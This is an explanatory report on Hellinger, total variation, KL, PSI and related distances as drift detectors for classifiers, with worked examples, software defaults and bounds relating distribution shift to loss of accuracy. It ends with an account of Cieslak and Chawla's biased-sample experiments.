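# Hellinger and other feature-distribution distances as drift detectors, and whether they predict loss of classifier accuracy

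## How two windows of data are compared

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as e-mails into spam and legitimate mail, or loan applicants into likely and unlikely to repay. Its developers fit it to past cases whose true classes, called labels, they already know. Once the classifier is in use, the world keeps changing, and its accuracy can fall. To detect such changes, a drift detector measures how far recent data are from older data and raises an alarm when the result passes a threshold. The Hellinger distance, named after the German mathematician Ernst Hellinger, is one such measure.

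When labels are available, we can check a classifier by comparing its predictions with the outcomes and counting the errors, but labels often arrive late or never. Suppose an online lender uses a classifier to predict, from an applicant's age, income and device (phone or computer), whether the applicant will repay a one-year loan. The lender learns the outcome a year after the decision, and never learns it for applicants it turns down. In risk decisions like this, a model runs for months before any labels come in, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026).

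*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated how late labels delay an alarm on a classifier for mental-health data. The classifier receives 300 new cases a day while its precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, declines. An alarm set to respond to a drop of more than 5 percent fired soon after the decline began if labels arrived instantly. When labels came a week late, the alarm lagged by several of the simulation's 1.7-day steps. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it did not fire before the simulation ended.

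Operators therefore use label-free monitoring, in which they watch the inputs, which are available immediately, and treat a large change as a warning. In the same simulation, however, precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the input monitors gave a reliable signal.

### Kinds of shift

A feature is an input variable of a classifier, and the lender's classifier has three. A window, or batch, is a set of consecutive data points, such as one week's applicants. The reference window is the older set that newer data is compared with, usually data from training or validation.

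Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the features while the chance of each label given the features stays the same. For example, an advertising campaign might raise the share of phone applicants from 50 to 80 percent, while a phone applicant of a given age and income repays as often as before. Concept shift is a change in the chance of each label given the features. If rents rise, for instance, applicants of the same age and income, on the same devices, might default more often. Label shift is a change in the proportions of the classes while the distribution of the features within each class stays the same. A recession might raise the share of defaulters from 5 to 10 percent without changing the distribution of features among defaulters or among repayers.

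Papers use these names inconsistently. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of features and labels, "class drift" for what this report calls concept shift, and "pure covariate drift" for covariate shift. In one of its examples, half of a set of products are type a and half are type b, and each type has a 10 percent chance of a defect. The defect rate of type a then halves. The only feature, product type, is still evenly split, so any distance a monitor computes between the old and new feature distributions is zero, although the probability of the label (defective or not) has changed for half of all products.

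Label shift changes the distribution of the features, but the change can be small. If the share of defaulters among the lender's applicants doubles from 5 to 10 percent, the share of applicants in any income band can move by at most five percentage points, and by less when defaulters and repayers have similar incomes.

Feature distances should work best under covariate shift, because the features are what changes. Even then, the same change in the features can lower accuracy, raise it or leave it unchanged. Suppose the lender's classifier is right for 95 percent of computer applicants and 75 percent of phone applicants. When the campaign raises the share of phone applicants from 50 to 80 percent, overall accuracy falls from 85 to 79 percent. If the two groups' accuracies were swapped, the same change would raise overall accuracy from 85 to 91 percent. If they were equal, overall accuracy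 would stay the same.

A shift is harmful if it lowers accuracy by more than a chosen amount, and benign otherwise, including when it raises accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors on fourteen shifts and set the amount at about 4.8 percentage points, which would make the lender's six-point loss harmful. The paper also explains why the features alone cannot show whether a shift is harmful. Accuracy depends on how much of the data moves into or out of the region where the classifier makes mistakes, whereas a feature-based monitor responds to movement anywhere. An alarm when nothing has changed is a false alarm, and the paper also counts an alarm on a benign shift as one.

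### The Hellinger distance between two histograms

We can observe only samples from a distribution. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2022), in *Suitability of Different Metric Choices for Concept Drift Detection*, describe the usual procedure, which is to collect two windows of data, summarize each, compute a distance between the summaries, and rescale that distance so it can be used to decide whether drift has occurred. The most common summary is a histogram, which divides a feature's range into bins and records the share of the window's points in each. For a categorical feature, such as the device, each category is a bin.

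Let p₁, p₂, … be the shares in the reference window and q₁, q₂, … the shares in the new window. The Hellinger distance is

H = √( ½ · Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

where Σ adds up over all bins. For the lender's devices the reference shares are (0.5, 0.5) and the new shares (0.8, 0.2). The square roots are 0.707 and 0.707 against 0.894 and 0.447. Their differences, 0.187 and 0.260, have squares of 0.035 and 0.068, which add up to 0.103. Half of that is 0.051, and the square root of 0.051 gives H ≈ 0.227.

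Some papers leave out the factor ½, so their distance runs from 0 to √2 (about 1.414), and the same example gives 0.320. A reader comparing thresholds from different papers has to check which version each paper uses and divide thresholds on the larger scale by 1.414. All values below are on the scale from 0 to 1.

The distance can also be written as H² = 1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ). If the two histograms are identical, the sum equals 1 and H is at its minimum of 0. If no bin holds points from both windows, every product is zero and H is at its maximum of 1.

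The square roots also give extra weight to rare values. A bin that grows from 1 to 6 percent of the data adds roughly eighteen times as much to H² as a bin that grows from 50 to 55 percent. This may help a lender worried about an unusual group of applicants, but it also means that a handful of odd records can raise the distance.

### Other distances in common use

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. For the lender's devices it is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. It is also the most that the two distributions can differ in the probability they give to any single event. Like H, it lies between 0 and 1.

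Kullback–Leibler divergence is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), the average logarithm of the ratio between the shares. It depends on which window comes first, and in the device example it is 0.223 in one direction and 0.193 in the other. If a bin holds reference data but no new data, qᵢ is zero and the divergence is infinite. The *Supervisor User Guide*, the manual for a monitoring toolkit from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, says the divergence also breaks the triangle inequality (the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route) and so has no intuitive meaning as a distance plotted over time.

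Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of the two windows' Kullback–Leibler divergences from their average distribution. Unlike Kullback–Leibler divergence, it is symmetric, stays finite even with empty bins, and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693.

The population stability index, or PSI, is Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)(ln pᵢ − ln qᵢ), the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. Banks use it widely to check credit models. Under a common rule of thumb, values between 0.1 and 0.25 mean a small change and higher values a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes this rule and objections to it. The PSI is undefined if a bin is empty, so software usually replaces the zero share with a small positive one.

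Three other measures work without bins. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test plots, for each window, the share of points at or below each value of a feature, and takes the largest vertical gap between the two curves. It converts this gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed. Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other. It is measured in the feature's own units, so if every applicant earns 100 euros more, the distance is 100 euros. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two data points, to compare the average similarity within each window with the average similarity between windows. It can compare all features at once, but the result depends on the kernel.

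| Measure | Lender's devices, (0.5, 0.5) against (0.8, 0.2) | Range | When one window has an empty bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellinger | 0.227 | 0 to 1 | finite |
| Total variation | 0.300 | 0 to 1 | finite |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.223 or 0.193, by direction | 0 to infinity | infinite in one direction |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.051 | 0 to 0.693 | finite |
| PSI | 0.416 | 0 to infinity | undefined |

Hellinger distance is usually recommended because it is symmetric, has fixed limits and tolerates empty bins. Webb and colleagues chose it because it is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality, lies between 0 and 1, and resembles the Euclidean distance that most readers know. However, it ignores how far apart two bins are. If a tenth of the applicants move from the twenties into a previously empty age bin, H is the same whether that bin is the thirties or the sixties. Wasserstein distance would be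 larger for the sixties.

For small changes, all the measures in the table except total variation are closely related. For such changes, Jensen–Shannon divergence is nearly equal to H², and the PSI is nearly equal to 8H². In the device example, H² and Jensen–Shannon divergence are both 0.051, while 8H² is 0.411 and the PSI is 0.416. This fits the results of Hinder and colleagues, who ran many combinations of summary and distance on seven datasets. The choice of distance had only a marginal effect on whether a method detected drift, and the way of summarising the data had the largest effect.

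### Many features, and the choice of bins

A classifier may use dozens of features, and the simplest way to get a single distance from them is to compute H for each one and take the average. But the average can hide a large change in one feature. If one of ten features loses all overlap with its reference distribution and the other nine don't change, the average H is 0.1, which is lower than H for the device feature alone in the lender's example. The average also gives a feature that the classifier hardly uses the same weight as the one it depends on most.

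Separate histograms also cannot detect changes in how features are related. Suppose that in the reference window, half the applicants are young with low incomes and half are older with high incomes. In the new window, half are young with high incomes and half are older with low incomes. The age and income histograms are unchanged, so the distance for each feature is zero. A joint histogram of the two features would give H = 1, because no combination of age and income appears in both windows.

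Hinder and colleagues prove that feature-by-feature histograms can miss drift for this reason, whichever distance is used to compare them. They also tested this on several datasets. In one artificial dataset, the boundary between two classes rotates, and they added the label as an extra feature so that the drift was in the relationships between features. With windows of length 150, the feature-by-feature histogram distance between the data before and after the drift exceeded the distance between randomly shuffled halves in 48 percent of trials, no better than chance. Histograms along randomly chosen directions through the data detected the drift in every trial. MMD, which in principle covers all features jointly, did so in 50 percent. On four of the other datasets, the feature-by-feature histograms did as well as any other method, so whether they miss drift depends on the kind of drift.

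A joint histogram over all features would avoid the problem, but it needs too much data. Ten bins for each of fourteen features make 10¹⁴ cells, nearly all of them empty.

The choice of bins affects H even for a single feature. Merging bins lowers H or leaves it unchanged, because H does not measure movement within a bin. With a single bin, H is always zero. Very narrow bins can inflate H. Two samples of income to the nearest cent might share hardly any values, so with one-cent bins H would approach 1 even if both samples came from the same population. For credit models, Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, recommend at least five expected points in every bin, or ten to be cautious. They describe 10 to 20 bins as typical and advise against equal-width bins for skewed data. Another common rule sets the number of bins near the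 square root of the number of points.

### What the distance shows when nothing has changed

Two samples from the same population almost never have identical histograms. For example, 52 of 100 applicants may use a phone one week and 47 of 100 the next, purely by chance. Because H cannot be negative, these chance differences never cancel out, so the distance between two windows is almost always above zero even when the population stays the same.

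A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let πᵢ be the true share of bin i. For small differences, √pᵢ − √qᵢ is close to (pᵢ − qᵢ)/(2√πᵢ), and therefore

H² ≈ ⅛ · Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²/πᵢ

If both windows hold n independent points from the same population, the expected value of (pᵢ − qᵢ)² is 2πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)/n. Adding up over b bins gives

expected H² ≈ (b − 1)/(4n)

This is a rough approximation for well-filled bins, not a published formula for H. With the number of bins near the square root of n, it gives an H of about 0.15 for windows of 100 points and 0.09 for windows of 1,000. Under this square-root rule, halving H takes about sixteen times the data. With ten bins throughout, H would be near 0.05 at 1,000 points. Averaging H over many features makes it vary less from one window to the next but does not lower this floor, because every feature has its own.

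Karasan and Hekimoğlu derived a result of the same form for Jensen–Shannon divergence. If nothing has changed, the divergence follows a chi-square distribution with b − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by ⅛(1/n + 1/m) for windows of n and m points. With equal windows, the mean is again (b − 1)/(4n). Their 10,000 simulated pairs of ten-bin histograms followed the predicted curve closely. However, their reported average of 0.0023 matches the formula for 1,000 points per window, not the 500 they state.

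Fixed thresholds that ignore this floor can produce constant alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with fourteen features. Each day's batch was drawn from the reference data, so every alarm was false. With ten bins and the usual threshold of 0.2, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days when batches held 50 points, 29 days with 100 points, about 12 with 150, 1.6 with 200, and none once batches reached 300. Sampling error explains much of this, because a ten-bin feature in a batch of 50 has an expected PSI of 9/50, or 0.18, against a large reference window even without drift.

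In Singh's experiment, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and MMD both gave less than half a day of false alarms per month at every batch size. But few false alarms do not show that a detector is good at catching shifts. When Singh shifted the recorded ages by up to 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test caught the strongest shifts on up to 90 percent of days, while MMD with default settings caught almost none.

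One remedy is to let the threshold depend on the number of points and bins, as the chi-square formula does. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend another, a permutation test, when bins are sparse. The test pools the two windows, splits the points at random into two new windows of the same sizes, and computes the distance again. Repeating this a thousand times shows what distances chance alone produces with these data, and the detector can raise an alarm only if the real distance exceeds, say, 95 percent of them. The Hellinger Distance Drift Detection Method instead adapts its threshold to the distances it has computed so far.

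Such corrections establish that a change is real, but not that it is large enough to matter. With big windows, a test can detect changes too small to matter. If the lender compares two windows of 10,000 applicants and the phone share has risen from 50 to 52 percent, H is only 0.014. But chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a hundred comparisons, so a well-calibrated test raises an alarm. At the earlier accuracies of 95 and 75 percent, the classifier has lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy.

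### Default settings in monitoring software

MLRun, an open-source platform for running machine-learning systems, turns on a drift application by default when a user enables monitoring. The application builds a histogram of every numerical feature and computes the Hellinger distance, total variation (which MLRun calls "total variance distance") and Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training data and the new window. It then averages each measure over the features. The drift score is the mean of the Hellinger and total variation averages. A score of 0.5 or more counts as potential drift, and 0.7 or more as detected drift.

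These thresholds are high. The lender's device feature, treated as numerical with two bins, would score (0.227 + 0.300)/2, or 0.26. If every applicant switched to a phone, the feature would score 0.52, enough for "potential" if it were the classifier's only feature. If the classifier had ten features and five matched the training data perfectly, the other five would have to lose all overlap with it to bring the score to 0.5. In the worked example in MLRun's *Histogram Data Drift Demo*, the average Hellinger distance is 0.342 and the average total variation is 0.305, so the score is 0.324, below both thresholds.

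DataRobot's *Data Drift tab*, a page in the manual of a commercial platform, describes a dashboard that by default shows the PSI for each feature separately. Users can get the Hellinger distance and the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences through the programming interface. A numerical feature has thirteen bins: ten for the range of the training data, one each for values below and above that range, and one for missing values. The default threshold is a PSI of 0.15, which by the approximation PSI ≈ 8H² corresponds to a Hellinger distance of about 0.14. Above this threshold, the dashboard marks an important feature red and advises immediate investigation, and it marks a less important feature yellow. For most models the platform rates importance by permutation, measuring how much the model's results worsen when the feature's values are shuffled.

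Neither company's documentation justifies its thresholds in terms of accuracy. MLRun's *Model monitoring* page defines data drift as a change in the inputs that "potentially leads to model performance degradation", but doesn't state how much degradation goes with a score of 0.5 or 0.7. DataRobot's colours take account of how much the model relies on a feature, and its manual describes drift in important features as a possible warning about accuracy, but it gives no expected loss for the threshold of 0.15. The two defaults give opposite results when the lender's share of phone applicants rises from 50 to 80 percent. The PSI of 0.416 is well above DataRobot's threshold, while the score of 0.26 is about half of MLRun's threshold for potential drift.

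## What a Hellinger distance guarantees about accuracy

A given feature distance does not correspond to a known loss of accuracy, which makes a threshold on it harder to justify. A distance can bound the possible loss only if it compares the joint distributions of features and labels, which a monitor without labels cannot measure.

### From a change in the features to a change in error

Divide the possible inputs into regions. Let pᵢ be region i's share of the reference data, qᵢ its share of the new window, and eᵢ the classifier's error rate inside it. The overall error is the average of the regional error rates, weighted by the shares: Σ pᵢeᵢ before the shift and Σ qᵢeᵢ after it. Under covariate shift the eᵢ stay the same, because neither the classifier nor the chance of each label at a given input has changed. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

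change in error = Σ eᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 5 percent of the cases in one region and 30 percent in another, and the regions hold 80 and 20 percent of the reference data. Its overall error is 10 percent. If the shares move to 50/50, the error rises to 17.5 percent. If they move to 95/5, it falls to 6.25 percent. The Hellinger distance is positive in both cases, at 0.227 when the error rises and 0.168 when it falls.

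The size of the distance does not indicate whether the error will rise or fall either. A shift from 80/20 to 98/2 has the same Hellinger distance as the shift to 50/50, but lowers the error to 5.5 percent.

A classifier can lose more accuracy under covariate shift if its error rate varies more between regions. The shares that some regions gain add up to the total variation distance, and so do the shares that other regions lose. The error can therefore rise by at most the total variation distance times the gap between the highest and lowest regional error rates. If the error rate is the same in every region, the classifier loses no accuracy. In the example, the maximum rise is 0.3 × 25, or 7.5 percentage points, which equals the actual rise from 10 to 17.5 percent.

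For the guarantee to hold, either the regions must be small enough that the error rate is uniform within each, or the distribution of the data within each region must stay the same. Every region that receives new data must also contain reference data, because otherwise the classifier's error rate there is unknown.

If these conditions hold, an operator can estimate the new error directly, without a distance. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that weights each labelled reference case by how much more common its features have become. But this works only if the operator knows that the shift is a covariate shift. The paper proves that one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data only when the assumptions about the shift allow only one value for the probability of each label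 given the features.

A small example shows how much the assumption matters. A second lender's classifier uses one feature, whether an applicant's income is low, and predicts default for every low earner. A fifth of the lender's past applicants defaulted. Low earners made up 60 percent of the defaulters and 10 percent of the repayers, so they were 20 percent of all applicants. The classifier was wrong for 16 percent of applicants. In a new month, 30 percent of applicants are low earners.

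If this is covariate shift, low earners still default 60 percent of the time and the others 10 percent, so the error is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19 percent. If it is label shift, the share of defaulters must have doubled to 40 percent. The classifier still misses 40 percent of defaulters and wrongly flags 10 percent of repayers, so the error is 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 10 = 22 percent. The incoming feature data are identical in the two cases, so H is 0.08 in both. Garg and colleagues prove the same point for a feature distributed as a mixture of two overlapping bell curves.

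When the regional error rates themselves change, from eᵢ to eᵢ′, the formula gains a second term:

change in error = Σ eᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) + Σ qᵢ (eᵢ′ − eᵢ)

The first term is the effect of the change in the feature distribution, and the second is the effect of concept shift. A feature monitor measures the shares pᵢ and qᵢ but not the new error rates eᵢ′, so it cannot measure the second term.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) develops a decomposition of this kind for datasets whose features overlap only partly. It compares the relationship between features and labels on a distribution of inputs common to both datasets. One term is the change in accuracy due to a change in that relationship. The other two are the changes due to the features shifting from the training data to the common distribution, and from there to the new data. The method needs labels for the new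 data, so it can explain a fall in accuracy only after they arrive.

### The largest loss that a distance allows

The simplest guarantee uses the total variation distance, which limits the change in the probability of any event. One such event is that the classifier is wrong, so the new error is at most the old error plus the total variation distance. Nguyen and colleagues state the bound with twice the total variation distance, which is correct but looser than necessary.

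Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, proved a bound in terms of the Hellinger distance. Let E be the classifier's error on the reference distribution, and consider every distribution within Hellinger distance ρ of it. Then

worst error ≤ E + 2(1 − ρ²) · √(ρ²(2 − ρ²)) · √(E(1 − E)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2E)

provided that ρ² ≤ 1 − √E. For a classifier with 10 percent error, the condition allows any ρ up to 0.83. The bound requires nothing else of the classifier, whose inner workings can remain unknown.

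The proof represents each distribution as a vector whose entries are the square roots of its probabilities. This vector has length 1 because the probabilities add up to 1. The inner product of two such vectors is Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), which equals 1 − H², so the Hellinger distance H determines the angle between them.

A third vector is the same as the reference vector, except that every entry where the classifier is wrong is set to zero. Its inner product with the reference vector is the reference accuracy. The inner products among the three vectors form a 3 × 3 Gram matrix, whose only unknown value is the inner product of the new distribution's vector with the third vector. The determinant of a Gram matrix is never negative, which confines the unknown value to an interval. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then converts the lower end of that interval into a minimum for the new accuracy, and hence a maximum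 for the new error.

A shorter way to bound classification error uses only the fact that merging bins never raises H. Merge all combinations of features and label into two bins, "right" and "wrong". A classifier with 10 percent error has shares of 0.9 and 0.1. If its error rises to 32.4 percent, the shares become 0.676 and 0.324, and the Hellinger distance between the two histograms is 0.2. Any higher error would need a greater distance, so when the distance between the original distributions of features and label is 0.2, the error can't exceed 32.4 percent. No tighter bound is possible, because a shift that multiplies the probability of every mistake by one factor and of every correct case by another reaches this one.

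The theorem also has a version for the lowest possible error. The table applies both bounds to a classifier with 10 percent error. Its last column gives the upper bound from total variation when only H is known. This bound uses the largest total variation distance that H permits, H√(2 − H²).

| Hellinger distance between the joint distributions | Lowest possible error | Highest possible error | Ceiling from total variation |
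|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.2% | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 32.4% | 38.0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

Even a small Hellinger distance allows a wide range of possible errors. In the two-region example, the distance was 0.227, so the error could be anywhere from 0 to 36 percent. The actual error was 17.5 percent for one move and 5.5 percent for the other.

If the total variation distance itself is known, it sometimes gives a lower ceiling on error than the Hellinger distance does. Suppose 4 percent of applicants switch to a kind of device absent from the reference data, and nothing else changes. The total variation distance is 0.04, so a classifier with 10 percent error can rise to at most 14 percent. The Hellinger distance is 0.142, because the square roots give extra weight to rare values, and it gives a ceiling of 25 percent. For classifiers that seldom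 err, the Hellinger ceiling is usually lower. With 1 percent error and H = 0.1, it is 5.7 percent, against 15.1 percent from the total-variation calculation used for the table.

Weber and colleagues tested the bound on several datasets, the largest of them ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used EfficientNet-B7, a large image-recognition network. The true reference error is unknown in practice, so they estimated it from a sample and widened the limits to hold with 99 percent confidence. For ImageNet, they plotted the highest and lowest possible error at each distance. The limits were narrower than the trivial range of 0 to 100 percent, and Weber and colleagues describe them as the first such guarantee for a problem of that size.

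Earlier guarantees mostly used Wasserstein distance. They required the classifier's output to change smoothly with its input, and the constants that measure this smoothness are intractable to compute for large networks. A Hellinger bound does not need smoothness because a small H means that most of the probability has stayed where it was. But H can be large even when the inputs barely move. If every input moves slightly to a value that never occurred before, H is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing, though the classifier may be just as accurate as before.

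Weber and colleagues compared the limits with actual errors in two further experiments. They generated 100,000 random changes in the class proportions for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and Yelp, a set of customer reviews. The measured errors stayed well within the limits. Random changes rarely produce the worst case, and these experiments changed only the class proportions, while the limits have to cover every kind of shift.

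In the other experiment, a classifier learned to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4, which were green in the training images, from 5 to 9, which were red. It relied on colour and failed when the colours were swapped. Mixing original and swapped images produced shifts of intermediate size, and for these mixtures the ceiling was close to the measured error. If a tenth of the images have swapped colours, H is 0.227, and the ceiling for a classifier that makes no mistakes on the original images is 10 percent. A classifier that relies on colour alone gets exactly that tenth wrong. So the ceiling is close to the actual error when all the new data fall where the classifier fails.

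### Why a monitor cannot read off the ceiling

The theorem uses the Hellinger distance between joint distributions, which give the probability of every combination of features and label. Under covariate shift, this equals the distance between the full feature distributions, so unlabelled data would in principle be enough to estimate it. But Weber and colleagues describe estimating such distances as largely an open problem. The raw samples can't be used in place of the distributions, because any continuous distribution is at Hellinger distance 1 from a finite set of points.

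Under label shift, the Hellinger distance between the joint distributions of features and labels equals the distance between the class proportions. If the share of defaulters doubles from 5 to 10 percent, the joint distance is 0.068, whatever the features are. The distance between the feature distributions can be much smaller, and it is zero if defaulters and repayers have the same feature distribution.

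Monitoring software usually computes a distance for each feature, and some programs then average these distances. *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017) notes that adding features never reduces the Hellinger or total variation distance. The distance over all features together is therefore at least as large as the largest single-feature distance, and usually well above the average.

For independent features, the joint value of 1 − H² is the product of the individual values, which makes the gap between the average and joint distances easy to calculate. Suppose ten independent features each shift by H = 0.1. The average is 0.1, but the joint value of 1 − H² is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, so the joint distance is 0.31. For a classifier with 10 percent error, putting the average into the formula gives an error ceiling of 20 percent, while the correct ceiling is 48 percent. A measured average can also overstate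 the change, because chance differences between samples raise every estimated distance.

When features are dependent, single-feature distances can all be 0 despite a shift, as in the earlier example of age and income. With each feature coded as 0 or 1, the reference window is half 00 and half 11, and the new window is half 01 and half 10. Both single-feature distances are 0, while the joint distance is 1.

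Suppose the correct label always equals the first feature, and the second feature matches the first in every reference case but in no new case. A classifier that reads only the first feature is always right, while one that reads only the second is right on every reference case and wrong on every new one. The average of the single-feature distances is 0 for both classifiers, and the joint distance is 1 for both, so neither distance can be used to tell which classifier fails.

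Even a perfect estimate of the joint distribution of the features can miss concept shift. Suppose a classifier with two classes errs on 10 percent of cases everywhere in the feature space, and then the two labels swap meaning while the features keep their distribution. Its error jumps to 90 percent, but every distance between the old and new features is 0. The theorem still holds, because the joint distance with labels included is 0.632 and the ceiling on error at that distance is exactly 90 percent, but computing that distance requires the labels. The labels in a rotating checkerboard, an artificial dataset that researchers have used to test drift detectors, can likewise change while the features stay evenly spread.

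Even without these obstacles, common thresholds allow large losses of accuracy. If a classifier reads a single categorical feature and the shift is a pure covariate shift, that feature's distance equals the joint distance. DataRobot's default threshold is equivalent to a Hellinger distance of about 0.14, at which such a classifier's error could rise from 10 percent to about 25 percent without triggering the alarm.

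### Only movement into or out of the mistakes matters

Nguyen and colleagues prove a short lemma that explains exactly why distance and harm come apart. Call the set of all combinations of features and label that the classifier gets wrong its mistake region, M. For each combination, let r be its probability in the new data divided by its probability in the reference data, and let ℓ be 1 inside M and 0 outside it. Then

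old accuracy − new accuracy = average of (r − 1) · ℓ over the reference distribution

The proof starts with the new error, which is the new probability of M and equals the average of r · ℓ over the reference distribution. Subtracting the old error, which is the average of ℓ over the same distribution, leaves the average of (r − 1) · ℓ. Since ℓ is zero outside M, the values of r there don't affect the difference.

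The lemma assumes that the classifier stays fixed, that both distributions have densities on a common scale, and that every combination that can occur in the new data could also occur in the reference data. Without the last condition, r would involve division by zero. The example with 00 and 11 violates that condition, but the loss of accuracy there is still the new probability of M minus the old one, as it is for any shift.

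The lemma does not require covariate shift, unlike the region-by-region formula. That formula is a special case of the lemma in which eᵢ is the fraction of region i's cases that fall in M. M contains combinations of features and label, so a monitor without labels cannot identify which new cases belong to it. For example, a phone applicant with a low income may be inside M if they repay and outside it if they default.

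A feature distance, by contrast, responds to changes anywhere. Nguyen and colleagues give an example of two shifts with equal total variation, one that moves data into the mistake region and one that moves data out of it. They conclude that no feature-based monitor can be perfectly calibrated to harm, including their own, which raised false alarms on some of the benign shifts among the fourteen they studied.

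The calculations above show that the size of the Hellinger distance does not determine how much accuracy is lost. If a classifier has 10 percent error and all the inputs it gets right are replaced by inputs that never occurred before but that it also gets right, the joint Hellinger distance is 0.949, close to the maximum, and accuracy does not change. Yet error can rise from 10 to 15 percent at a joint distance of only 0.054. With ten bins and 1,000 points per window, chance alone produces a distance of about that size for a single feature. No threshold on the joint distance can therefore detect every five-point loss of accuracy without also flagging some shifts that leave accuracy unchanged.

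A classifier's error rate is also a weak indicator of drift, since it can stay stable while the data change. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of drift detection, calls the connection between a model's loss and changes in the relationship between features and labels "rather vague", because it depends heavily on the kind of model and the set-up. The survey therefore advises against using a model's errors to detect drift when the aim is to monitor the data themselves.

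The Hellinger distance between joint distributions gives an upper bound on how much accuracy a classifier can lose, but the actual loss may be smaller. The feature distances that monitors compute give no such bound. They can still be useful warnings if real shifts tend to move data towards inputs that the classifier often gets wrong. This would happen, for example, if a classifier errs most on inputs that were rare in its training data and those inputs then become common.

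## Nine datasets with deliberately biased test samples

Experiments are needed to show whether real shifts tend to move data towards a classifier's mistakes. In *Detecting Fractures in Classifier Performance* (2007), Cieslak and Chawla carried out the first systematic study of this question using the Hellinger distance. They claimed that divergence between the training data and new data reveals where a classifier will fail. To test this, they deliberately removed parts of their test data, so they knew how each sample was biased.

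### Three ways to remove data

The nine datasets ranged in size from 937 images of possible oil slicks to 13,657 records from Compustat, a financial database. Each had between 5 and 49 features. Cieslak and Chawla used about half of each dataset for training, 20 percent for validation and 30 percent for testing. They trained four kinds of classifier with default settings: a decision tree, naive Bayes (which treats features as independent within each class), nearest neighbours (which classifies each case using the five most similar training cases) and a support vector machine (which separates the classes by the widest possible margin).

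They then removed a quarter or half of the test cases in one of three ways. In random removal ("missing completely at random"), every case was equally likely to be deleted. In visible-feature removal ("missing at random"), they sorted the cases by one feature and deleted those with the highest values. In hidden-feature removal ("missing not at random"), they deleted the same cases and also replaced that feature with "Unknown" in the remaining cases. They repeated this for every feature and averaged the results.

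Suppose a computer fault deletes a quarter of a lender's applications at random. This is random removal, and the remaining applicants are still typical. If the highest-earning quarter goes to a competitor instead, this is visible-feature removal if the application form still asks for income, and hidden-feature removal if it no longer does.

The review *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder, Chawla and colleagues, 2012) matches these cases to kinds of shift. Random removal causes no shift, visible-feature removal can cause covariate shift, and hidden-feature removal can cause covariate shift, label shift, concept shift or a mixture. In the lender's case, concept shift arises because the high earners among 30-year-old phone applicants have left. Such an applicant is now less likely to repay than before, and the form no longer records the income that would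 explain the change.

### From predicted probabilities to single features

The procedure has three steps, none of which needs labels for the new data. The first applies the Kruskal–Wallis test to the classifier's predicted probabilities. The test pools the probabilities for the validation and test cases, ranks them, and checks whether one set has a higher average rank than chance would explain. Random removal left the results close to those for the untouched test data. After visible-feature or hidden-feature removal, the predicted probabilities differed significantly from those on the validation set.

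If the outputs have changed, the operator next applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each feature. The table gives the average share of features that failed this test at the 95 percent confidence level.

| Dataset | Features | Nothing removed | Half removed at random | Half removed by a visible feature | Half removed by a hidden feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compustat | 20 | 40.0% | 34.7% | 67.2% | 65.5% |
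| E-State | 12 | 0% | 0.7% | 17.4% | 13.6% |
| Mammography | 6 | 0% | 2.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Oil | 49 | 0% | 0.5% | 39.7% | 38.6% |
| Page | 10 | 30.0% | 10.0% | 59.0% | 54.4% |
| Pendigits | 16 | 0% | 2.7% | 52.3% | 49.2% |
| Phoneme | 5 | 0% | 0% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| Satimage | 36 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Segment | 19 | 5.3% | 3.3% | 44.6% | 42.1% |

Compustat's high share with nothing removed is expected because its training and test records come from different two-year periods. Random removal lowered the share in Compustat and Page. Cieslak and Chawla suggest that the removal deleted unusual values, but a simpler explanation is that the test has less power to detect a difference in a smaller sample.

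Features also tended to fail the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test together, because removing cases based on one feature changes the distributions of related features. The test therefore could not reliably identify the feature that Cieslak and Chawla had used to remove cases, so in the third step they used the Hellinger distance to find it. They divided each continuous feature into 30 bins of equal width, computed the distance between training and test data for each feature, and averaged the distances. Their formula leaves out the factor ½.

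A bar chart shows the average distances as percentage increases over the distance for the untouched test data, on a scale that runs to 700 percent. Random removal gave the smallest distances, hidden-feature removal larger ones, and visible-feature removal the largest.

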